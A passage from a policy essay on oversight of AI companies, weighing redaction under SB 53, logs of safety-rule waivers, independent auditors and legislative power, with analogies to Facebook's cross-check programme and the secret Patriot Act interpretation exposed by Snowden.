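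SB 53 allows redaction with reasons, which works best on a document that the public already knows about. A reader who sees that a paragraph was removed for "cybersecurity" can ask whether a definition really belongs in that category, but wouldn't know to ask if the definition were in a separate, unpublished memo.

A log of waivers would have been the most direct way to expose cross-check. Even a yearly total would have shown that Facebook was setting aside its normal procedure for millions of accounts. An AI company's log might record that it released a model before finishing a required test, which executive approved this, and when the test was due. Customers could then see whether temporary exceptions kept becoming permanent.

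But a company records a waiver only when it admits that the rule applies. OpenAI denied that its framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would have had no waiver to record. A log would need to include important interpretations as well as exceptions, or companies could avoid it by calling an exception an interpretation.

Auditors can examine documents that would be dangerous to publish, and several American proposals would give them a larger role than they have under the White House accord. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), under a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July, licensed outside organisations would assess large AI developers every six months. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for such organisations. Many of the bills acknowledge that few agreed standards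 exist for assessing either the AI systems or the assessors.

An auditor also depends on what the company reveals. The Oversight Board had a formal role in reviewing Meta's decisions, and cross-check was a central issue when it considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021. The board later complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about the programme, and it reviewed cross-check in detail only after Haugen's documents became public.

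Legislators have more power than auditors, but secrecy can prevent them from using it. In May 2011 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, in a way that would shock Americans. They could not explain what they meant, and Congress renewed the relevant powers that month. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a court order that showed the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later Congress ended this bulk collection and required the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, redacted where necessary.

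Some members of Congress had known about the interpretation for years but could not change it. Publication let voters, the courts and technology companies put pressure on the other members. This is much stronger evidence for disclosure than the Facebook case, because the government lost the power to do what the secret interpretation had allowed.

Snowden and Haugen both went to the press. The law protects disclosures to the press much less than reports to the authorities, which are the kind SB 53 covers. Such a report may get a hidden exception corrected without putting a dangerous document on the internet, but the public may never hear of it.
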